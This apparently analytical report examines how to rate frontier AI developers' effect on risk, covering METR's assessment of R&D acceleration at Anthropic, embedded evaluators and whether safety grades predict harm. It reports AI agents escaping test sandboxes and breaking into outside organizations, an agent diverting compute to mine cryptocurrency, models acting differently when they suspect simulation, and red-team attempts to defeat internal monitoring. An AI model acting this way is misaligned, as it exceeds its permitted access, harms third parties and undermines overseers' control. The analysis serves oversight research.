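|---|---|---|---|
| Risk left from its own systems, including internal ones | Outside reviews of its risk reports and tests of its monitoring | The developer and the assessors it lets in | Direction clear, size possibly wrong by a factor of ten |
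| Contribution to the frontier's pace | Growth in its models' scores, and how long rivals take to match them | The developer for unreleased models, the public for the rest | Size very uncertain, direction mostly agreed |
| Effect on rivals' speed and safeguards | Rivals' release dates, testing times and policies before and after its moves | The rivals | Size and direction both disputed |
| Use others make of its safety research | Methods that rivals have adopted | The rivals' safety teams | Size very uncertain, direction probably good |
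| Effect on law | Lobbying records and changes to bills | Public registers, legislators and lobbyists | Direction differs from bill to bill |

Outsiders know more about the risk from a developer's own systems than about the developer's other effects on risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR got access to several developers' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and the developers told it how they use and monitor AI internally. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and plans to do so again, which is roughly what a rater would want.

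The total has to include failures during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor inside the company. Whether anyone would stop it depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. METR's *Updates* list two attempts, each lasting three weeks, to defeat the systems that monitor internal AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that METR reported in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

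A rater would still have to turn such findings into a number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. A chance of one in 100 and a chance of one in 10,000 can both count as low, but they would contribute very different amounts to an estimate of the developer's net effect.

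To estimate how much a developer speeds up the frontier, a rater could remove its models from the record and see how much later other developers reached each level of capability. If one company reaches a level in January and the next reaches it in May, the simplest estimate is that the first company brought that level forward by four months. The true figure is larger if the second company hurried because of the first, and smaller if the first company's researchers would otherwise have been working for the second.

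The result also depends on the curve the rater fits to the scores. Epoch AI, a research group, tests for acceleration by fitting seven kinds of trend, including a constant rate, a line with a single break, and an exponential. A rater who fits only a constant rate can't detect when anybody sped the field up.

Revenue is a slower signal of pace, because it pays for the computing power behind later models. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate once it earned most of the industry's revenue, the whole industry's money for computing would grow faster.

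The effect on rivals is harder to establish. For example, on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to let in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, which would make it a clear case of a rival copying a safeguard. But OpenAI presented the resulting program as fulfilling a White House accord that Anthropic had also signed, and the program gives evaluators less access than Altman had promised. A rater would have to decide how much of the program to credit to Anthropic and how much a partial copy is worth.

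That case is unusually easy to assess because both pledges were public. But when a company moves a launch forward by a month, the reasons are in its internal emails and board papers. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what it knows about the pace of its research, but Congress would have to subpoena Anthropic's rivals too to learn how Anthropic affects them.

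For safety research, a rater would want to know which of a developer's methods other developers use, since a count of papers reveals little about that. Rivals sometimes describe their methods in public, and a confidential survey of their safety teams could fill some gaps. The rater would then have to subtract any help the research gives to capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell.

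The effect of lobbying on a law is, roughly, the change it makes to the expected benefit:

expected benefit of a bill = chance that it passes × reduction in risk if it does

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing and would cut total risk by 1 percentage point, for an expected benefit of 0.5 points. A company persuades legislators to weaken it, so that it would cut risk by only 0.6 points, and then supports it publicly, which raises its chances to 90%. The expected benefit is now 0.54 points, so the company's net effect is slightly positive, as its defenders would claim. If the bill's original chances had been 60%, the expected benefit would have fallen from 0.6 points to 0.54, and critics who accused the company of gutting the bill would be right about the net effect.

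### What METR found at Anthropic

Researchers have made the most progress in measuring pace, mostly at one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

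METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that growth on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

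Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI.

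Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out.

The access also corrected an impression that Anthropic had given. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is Anthropic's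 early warning level, and METR thinks the July models had plausibly crossed it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further progress. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it makes rating harder, because publishing evidence about acceleration could itself accelerate development. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the most important conclusions.

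Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The check would have shown a rater how much of Anthropic's frontier computing goes to safety research, which Anthropic gives as its reason for being at the frontier.

Even unredacted, METR's figure would not be enough to rate Anthropic's impact. METR compared Anthropic's present with its past, but a rater would have to compare the industry with what it would have been without Anthropic. If AI also doubled the speed of research at OpenAI, the frontier might have moved almost as fast without Anthropic. Nobody has published the same measurement for OpenAI, but Mowshowitz reports that the company has since released data on how well successive models predict text, which a rater could use as a partial substitute.

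### From busier engineers to faster progress

Before METR's assessment, outsiders had to infer Anthropic's pace from weaker evidence, and they may have to do the same for companies that refuse access. When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it reported a roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity, based on an internal survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much more analysis it takes to turn a figure like that into an estimate of pace.

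Redwood interprets the gain as being equivalent to every employee working four times as fast at everything. Faster staff still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power, so research speeds up by less than the staff do. Redwood also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. This gives:

pace of progress = 2/3 × (staff speed)^0.55 + 1/3

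If staff work four times as fast, the pace rises to about 1.75 times what it was. But Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which puts the multiple anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1. Redwood also doubted the fourfold figure and guessed that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast, for which its formula gives a multiple of about 1.2.

Redwood estimated that staff would have to work about 5 times as fast for the pace to double, and thought another group's forecasting model implied about 8 times as fast. Anthropic had written that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be a speedup of about 40 times if it meant the same thing by uplift. So a survey result of 8 could mean that the pace had more than doubled, just doubled, or was still far from doubling.

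The survey was another weak point. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of its models for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way the company framed them. Redwood would like a third party to survey the staff instead, using the same method at every company.

Counting code has similar problems. Kwa tried to estimate how much faster research goes when a company's engineers produce several times as much code, but warned that his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. A company might write more code because its research is going faster, or because it now tries many ideas it would once have rejected as not worth the effort.

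### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, a METR team has had more lasting access to Anthropic. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

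Such a team could supply good evidence on residual risk, including from internal systems, and update the estimate of Anthropic's pace. It could also learn whether Anthropic's managers time releases to beat competitors, though it could not see from inside Anthropic how those competitors respond.

The four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November have narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone would notice. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire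 will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce may not publish results about the internal model, so a public rating that relied on its findings would leave out internal systems.

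These assessments concern OpenAI's residual risk and would add almost no information about its pace or influence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than anyone else to compare their pace and see how each reacts to the other. Its confidentiality duties probably prevent it from using one company's secrets in a report on the other. It could ask both for permission to publish a joint finding, much as participants in its frontier risk report approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

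All of this access depends on the companies' consent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. During the Anthropic assessment, a METR team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

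Audits required by law would not depend on developers' goodwill. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If the auditors mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will provide evidence about its conduct and some evidence about residual risk. They would need a much wider mandate to examine when a company releases its models or how it divides its computing power.

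| Source of data | Risk from own systems | Own pace | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Some | Yes, with most of the key evidence redacted | No |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Anthropic's intentions only |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, within agreed limits | No | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Some | Only with a wider mandate | No |

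None of these sources would show how much others use a developer's safety research or how the developer has changed the law. Raters could study both without anyone's permission by interviewing rivals' researchers and legislators' staff, but the answers would depend on who agreed to talk.

### Choices that data cannot settle

Even with perfect data on all five quantities, a rater would have to choose what to compare the developer with, and that choice depends on who will use the rating. If the engineer turns down Anthropic's offer, the company hires the next candidate, so her decision depends on how she differs from that candidate and on what she would do elsewhere. An investor gives Anthropic money by buying new shares but not by buying them from another shareholder. A legislator cares about what a rule would do if every developer had to obey it and, like the engineer and the investor, isn't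 deciding whether Anthropic should have been founded.

The time horizon can reverse the result. Suppose that without a certain developer, dangerous systems would arrive in 2031 and bring a 10% chance of catastrophe that year. With the developer, they arrive in 2029, but its safety research has cut the chance to 9%. A rater who counts harm up to the end of 2030 would find that the developer adds 9 percentage points of risk, while one who counts up to 2040 would find that it lowers risk by 1 point. The first rater exaggerates the harm of acceleration, and the second ignores the value of the two extra years people would live if a catastrophe came later.

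Raters would also have to decide which risks to include. A developer might bring the danger of losing control of AI closer while spreading filters that make biological attacks less likely. To combine the two effects, a rater needs a common unit, and someone who counts only human extinction will weight them very differently from someone who counts deaths. If the risks include one company or government gaining too much power, a developer's large lead may count against it even if its models are safe.

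Finally, a rater has no neutral way to treat an effect when experts disagree about its direction. Suppose three experts think a developer's presence at the frontier lowers risk by 2 points because it keeps a worse company from leading, and three others think it raises risk by 2 points by intensifying the race. The average is zero, which all six consider wrong. Leaving the effect out of the total also counts it as zero. Reporting a range from −2 to +2 is more honest, but readers can't tell from it that none of the experts believes the values in the middle. The rater could instead publish a separate total for each view and explain what someone would have to believe to accept it.

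### A scorecard with ranges

In this invented example, a rater has settled all those choices for one developer. The rater measures the developer's effects in percentage points of total risk up to 2040, compared with a world in which nobody founded it. Positive numbers mean more risk.

| Effect | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from its own systems | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Frontier's pace | 0.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
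| Rivals' speed and safeguards | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Others' use of its safety research | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Law | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The middle values add up to +0.7, so the best guess is that the developer does some harm. If the rater is 90% confident in each range and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 90% range for the total runs from about −2.1 to +3.5.

A rater could convert this estimate into a letter grade. An A would mean that the developer lowers risk by more than 2 points, a B that it lowers risk by 0.5 to 2, a C that it changes risk by less than 0.5 either way, a D that it raises risk by 0.5 to 2, and an F that it raises risk by more than 2. The best guess of +0.7 earns a D, but the range covers every grade from A to F, and the chance that the true value falls in the D band is only about one in three. A reader who saw a D would reasonably think the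 rater was more certain than that.

A rater could report the same information as a probability of net harm, which here is about 66%. This shows the uncertainty and is still useful, as a 66% chance of rain is to someone planning a picnic. But it leaves out the size of the harm, so a developer that would almost certainly add 0.1 points would look worse than this one, which might add 3. The probability also depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. A rater who is too pessimistic about competition, for example, could make several estimates too high. In the extreme case, where all the errors move together, the range for the total widens to between −4.8 and +6.2 and the probability of net harm falls to 58%.

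Publishing the separate lines avoids much of this. An investor who thinks the rater is naive about lobbying could replace the figure for law and add up the column again. The lines also show where better evidence would help most. More than half of the total uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the effect on rivals, and companies have not yet granted any access designed to measure that effect. Even if embedded assessors narrowed the range for the developer's own systems to a single number, the range for the total would hardly change.

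### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics think an impact rating would mostly express what the raters already believe about racing. The invented scorecard gives this view some support. If a critic fixes the effect on rivals at +1.5, because she thinks the developer makes everyone hurry, the probability of net harm rises from 66% to 99%. A defender who uses the same evidence on the other four lines but fixes the effect on rivals at −2.5, because he thinks rivals copy the developer's safeguards, gets 13%.

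People who study the subject carefully also disagree about what acceleration would lead to. For its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more skeptical. The two groups also disagreed strongly about the probability of extreme events in society. A rating organization would probably get different results depending on which group it recruited its panel from, even if the companies stayed the same.

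Supporters can answer that good measurements do change minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After the assessment, many people concluded that very advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Opinions about Anthropic's pace depended on facts that an outsider could find out with eleven weeks and enough access.

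That works for pace because the company keeps the relevant records, but the effect on rivals is harder to establish. An investigator could find out that OpenAI shortened a test in the week after an Anthropic release, and perhaps even read the email that ordered it. This would be strong evidence about that one decision, but it would not show how OpenAI would have behaved over several years with Google as its main competitor. A rater's view of that will depend largely on how she thinks companies behave in a race. Until someone finds a better way to test it, the most defensible impact rating would give both the critic's 99% and the defender's 13%, leaving the engineer's original question largely unanswered.

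## Do developers with better practice scores cause less harm?

Defenders of practice ratings assume that companies with better grades cause less harm, and skeptics doubt it. Part of this dispute concerns only harm from a developer's own models. That part is easier to examine than a developer's effect on its rivals, because it is narrower and the public record for 2026 documents a good deal of such harm.

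A score has predictive validity if those who score higher tend to later do better on whatever the score is meant to indicate. For example, a driving theory test has predictive validity if people with high marks later have fewer crashes per mile. Even if two examiners agree on every mark, the test can fail to predict crashes, because people who know the rules don't always follow them.

### Break-ins during tests

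In July 2026, the month the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its latest grades, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

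The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the British government's AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests.

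Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. In August, CNN reported the Meta break-in in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

| Developer | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Incidents during tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face |
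| Anthropic | C+ | Four break-ins it found itself, and one case reported by British testers |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Break-ins at three companies |
| Meta | D+ | A break-in at one company |
| xAI | D- | No similar case publicly known |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | No similar case publicly known |

The four companies with the best grades are also the only four that had break-ins. Four companies picked at random from the nine would be exactly these four only once in 126 times. Taken at face value, the table suggests that good risk assessment leads to break-ins.

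To some extent it does, because these accidents happened while companies and their partners were testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the kind of work that raises this grade. A company that doesn't run such tests can't have an accident in one. Its models may also be too weak to break into much, or they may break into systems later, on a customer's computer where nobody is watching.

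The grades didn't distinguish much among the leaders either. OpenAI led slightly in this domain, but its incident may have been the most serious. In July, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used an open path. It also described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models, but withdrew that description after a longer investigation. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

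It is more worrying for defenders of practice ratings that Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the problem, even though one reviewer in the July index had credited the company with strong tests for misaligned behavior. Anthropic says its checks before release did not show a problem this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The reviewer may still have been right that Anthropic's tests were among the best in the industry.

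### Harms the graders already knew about

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grades for current harms match developers' records better, but partly because the graders had already seen those records. In 2026, FLI added two indicators to this domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. If a company gets a low grade just after a scandal, the grade reflects the scandal and can't count as a prediction of it.

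xAI got an F in this domain after its chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people on an enormous scale. According to figures the Future of Life Institute collected, Grok generated about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. Researchers put the total at about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed its users and then restricted the feature on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app could still make such images.

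A fairer test is the grade xAI had before this became public in January 2026. A month earlier, it had a D overall, well below the top three. Readers who took that D as a warning were right, but xAI still ranked fourth of eight, so the ranking alone would have given them more reason to worry about Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C for current harms. Reviewers marked both companies down for lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or assisted people who then died. In one, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards in the months before his suicide. Google was a defendant in a case about Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees, but says that Character.AI is a separate company. The parties settled that case and four others in 2026. Another suit concerns Google's own chatbot, Gemini, which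 Google says repeatedly referred the man in the case to a crisis hotline.

Anthropic had the best grade for current harms, a B-, although the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements". News reports suggested that the US military may have used Claude to help choose targets in a February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls. By June Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that such use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

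The Future of Life Institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although most of its competitors also have defense contracts. If the reports are right and a developer shares responsibility for what an army does with its product, Anthropic is linked to more deaths than the institute's incident list records for all the other companies combined. If only the army is responsible, Anthropic has one of the better records. Researchers would have to decide whether developers share this responsibility before they could tell whether a safety score had predicted harm.

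### Whistleblowing policies and track records

FLI also directly compares companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct. Its staff scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five companies averaged more than 1.0. FLI reports that reviewers found a mismatch between policy and track record at three of the four higher-scoring companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) and at one of the other five (Alibaba Cloud).

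Some of these cases are disputed. OpenAI said it fired an executive for sexual discrimination, not for opposing a planned erotica feature, and a British judge dismissed all of one Google employee's claims. A lack of reported retaliation may also mean little, because employees without a protected way to complain may keep quiet. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reports at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

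One of the 29 scores matched what a company went on to do. Among the four companies with substantial policies, only Meta scored zero on whether it promises that non-disparagement agreements can't stop employees from raising safety concerns. The other three scored between 7 and 9. Reviewers marked Meta down for a non-disparagement agreement that binds a former director who wrote a memoir about the company and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A single match could be a coincidence, but specific provisions may predict conduct better than the average of all 29 scores, most of which concern other things.

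### Whether developers keep their promises

Policies can reduce harm only if companies follow them. The largest study of this, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, covers eight promises that 16 companies made from 2023 on. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence of meeting it. Two people scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76% of them before the team discussed the rest.

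The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The same three companies lead FLI's index, which is some evidence that highly ranked developers keep more of their promises. But the researchers could see only what companies had published, so a company that kept a promise in private received no credit for it.

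They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company undermined it in another way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. In 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading consumers about safety, with penalties of $375 million. The case concerned Meta's platforms in general more than its AI, but a parent relying on that point would have learned little about the danger.

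A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the binding text. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not properly identify 64% of significant changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one.

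Adding up Zhu's counts for the five developers that FLI also grades gives this comparison:

| Developer | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 117 | 88% |
| OpenAI | C | 32 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 40 | 58% |
| Meta | D+ | 24 | 46% |
| xAI | F | 66 | 65% |

The two top-ranked developers weakened the largest share of their commitments. They may have had more to weaken, since a company can't withdraw a promise to pause that it never made. The counts also leave out new commitments and five Anthropic revisions for which the company published every edit. Claude models did much of the coding, and no one else coded the documents independently of Zhu. Using different models changed the overall results by only a few points.

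Evidence of outright breaches is more anecdotal. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents cases collected by the Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. The clearest case concerns xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

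Gallagher also accuses OpenAI of releasing a model with strong hacking abilities without all the safeguards its framework required, and Google of updating a model without publishing new risk tests. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Google first said its earlier tests covered the update, then said it had run more. These accusations involve companies near the top and the bottom of the ranking. But Gallagher chose cases where companies seemed to fall short, so these cases can't show what share of its promises each company keeps.

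Nobody else has calculated that share, as far as the main surveys of the field show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard audits. Stelling and colleagues add that many commitments are too vague to check. This makes companies with precise commitments look worse, because breaches are easier to detect. Critics could catch xAI, for example, only after it had committed to a number.

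### Nine companies and no catastrophe

Even with perfect records of every incident, nine companies would be too few to settle the question. Suppose the true correlation between grades and safety is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That would be strong enough to be useful, but with only nine companies, researchers would need to observe a correlation of about 0.67 to rule out chance by the usual standard. They would therefore miss the real relation roughly three times in four.

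It is even harder to test whether the grades predict catastrophes, which the index is mainly about. Suppose that three careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and six careless ones each have a 2% chance. Although each careless developer is four times as dangerous, there is about an even chance that none of the nine causes a catastrophe within five years. Grades that ranked these developers correctly would then appear to have no predictive value.

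Leading developers also have far more opportunities to cause harm. A lawsuit about a chatbot is more likely when hundreds of millions of people use it, and a model can break into a well-defended system only if it is good at hacking. Comparing developers by raw numbers of incidents is therefore misleading, because the counts aren't adjusted for how widely used or how capable each developer's models are.

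Dividing incidents by use would correct for this, but the total number of incidents still matters, because a developer with a low incident rate and a billion users can hurt more people than a reckless developer with a thousand users.

### How looking for incidents makes a record worse

Careful developers also find more of their own mistakes and are more likely to publish them. The number of incidents on the public record depends on four things:

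reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share found × share disclosed

In this invented example, exposure is the number of tests each developer runs.

| Developer | Tests | Incidents per 1,000 tests | Actual incidents | Share found and disclosed | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Careless | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |

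The careless developer is ten times as dangerous per test but has a 59% chance of reporting no incidents. A journalist who compared the two developers' incident records would probably conclude that the careful one was more dangerous.

Something similar could explain part of Anthropic's record. The company reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organizations it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had not looked. The review missed the January incident. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Of the incidents in its record, only the one from the British testers would have become public without Anthropic's cooperation.

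During training, an agent from Alibaba, a lower-ranked developer, made an unauthorized connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, and its researchers described the incident in a paper. FLI listed it under major safety incidents, although reviewers credited Alibaba with handling it properly. If a competitor had the same accident and didn't disclose it, FLI would have no incident to list.

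These biases could explain why the best-graded companies have the most incidents, but they don't show that those companies are safer. The leading developers' models may be more dangerous because they are stronger, and better practices may not make up for the added danger. The incident record is compatible with both explanations.

### What a better test would need

Researchers could set the scores before the outcomes are known. FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and most of the break-ins became public afterwards, so its July grades are a reasonable starting point. But some of the break-ins had happened by June 3, so a fair test would count only later ones. It would also leave out the grade for current harms, which includes past incidents.

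The next requirement is a common way to count exposure. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the total to 7 runs. Dividing that by the 481 million transcripts in the company's wider search would lower the rate to one in 69 million, even though the events are nearly the same. Developers would have to agree on separate measures for different activities, such as conversations for chatbots and hours of work for agents.

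Incident reports would have to be mandatory and use one definition of an incident, and companies would need a duty to look for incidents as well as report those they notice. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford University AI institute HAI, notes that there are no standardized data for tracking several aspects of responsible AI over time, even as reports of incidents increase.

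Outside investigators would then have to establish what caused each incident, since a mislabeled network cable and a model that ignores evidence require different practices. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Current practice is far from this. When METR investigated OpenAI's July incident, a small team spent a total of six days on site, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

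Researchers could avoid much of the trouble with exposure and disclosure by giving every developer's models the same staged test. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An outside group could run such a test on models from all nine companies and compare the results with the grades. It could also treat each new model as a separate case to get more than nine data points, although models from the same company tend to share faults.

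One weakness of a staged test is that models may behave differently when they suspect a simulation. In Anthropic's version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and the company is cautious about what this implies for real situations. The test would also leave out the monitoring and security around the model, which account for much of a practice grade.

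All of this would test the grades only against incidents common enough to be counted. To extend the result to catastrophes, we would have to assume that developers with few break-ins are also less likely to lose control of a much more capable model. That is plausible if the same monitoring and containment would stop both. The assumption would fail for a model that behaves well in every test and causes serious trouble only once it is capable enough to succeed.

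## What ESG ratings show about scoring practices instead of effects

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Investors have bought them since the 1980s, so AI raters can learn from decades of experience. American regulators publish figures on pollution, fines and spills, so researchers can check whether companies with good scores do less damage.

Most buyers of ESG ratings are fund managers, who use them to exclude the lowest-rated companies or build funds from the highest-rated. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had promised to take ESG information into account. Bloomberg (2021) counted more than 160 providers of ESG ratings or data. One of them, MSCI, received about 40% of what investors spent on such data.

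### Risk to the company and harm to the world

A rater assessing a coal-fired power plant can estimate how much its owner would lose under a carbon tax, or how much damage the plant's emissions do to everyone else. Accountants call the first financial materiality and the second impact materiality. Double materiality is the principle that companies should report both. The European Union wrote it into its reporting rules in 2022, though it has since reduced the number of companies that must comply.

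Many ESG ratings cover only risks to the company. MSCI (2026) writes that the only purpose of its ratings is to measure a company's resilience to financially material risks. If nobody expects a carbon tax, a power plant's emissions need not hurt its owner's rating. Similarly, when MSCI raised a company's rating for environmental reasons, it mostly did so because the company had enough water for its own operations, not because the company had protected the water supply of towns near its plants.

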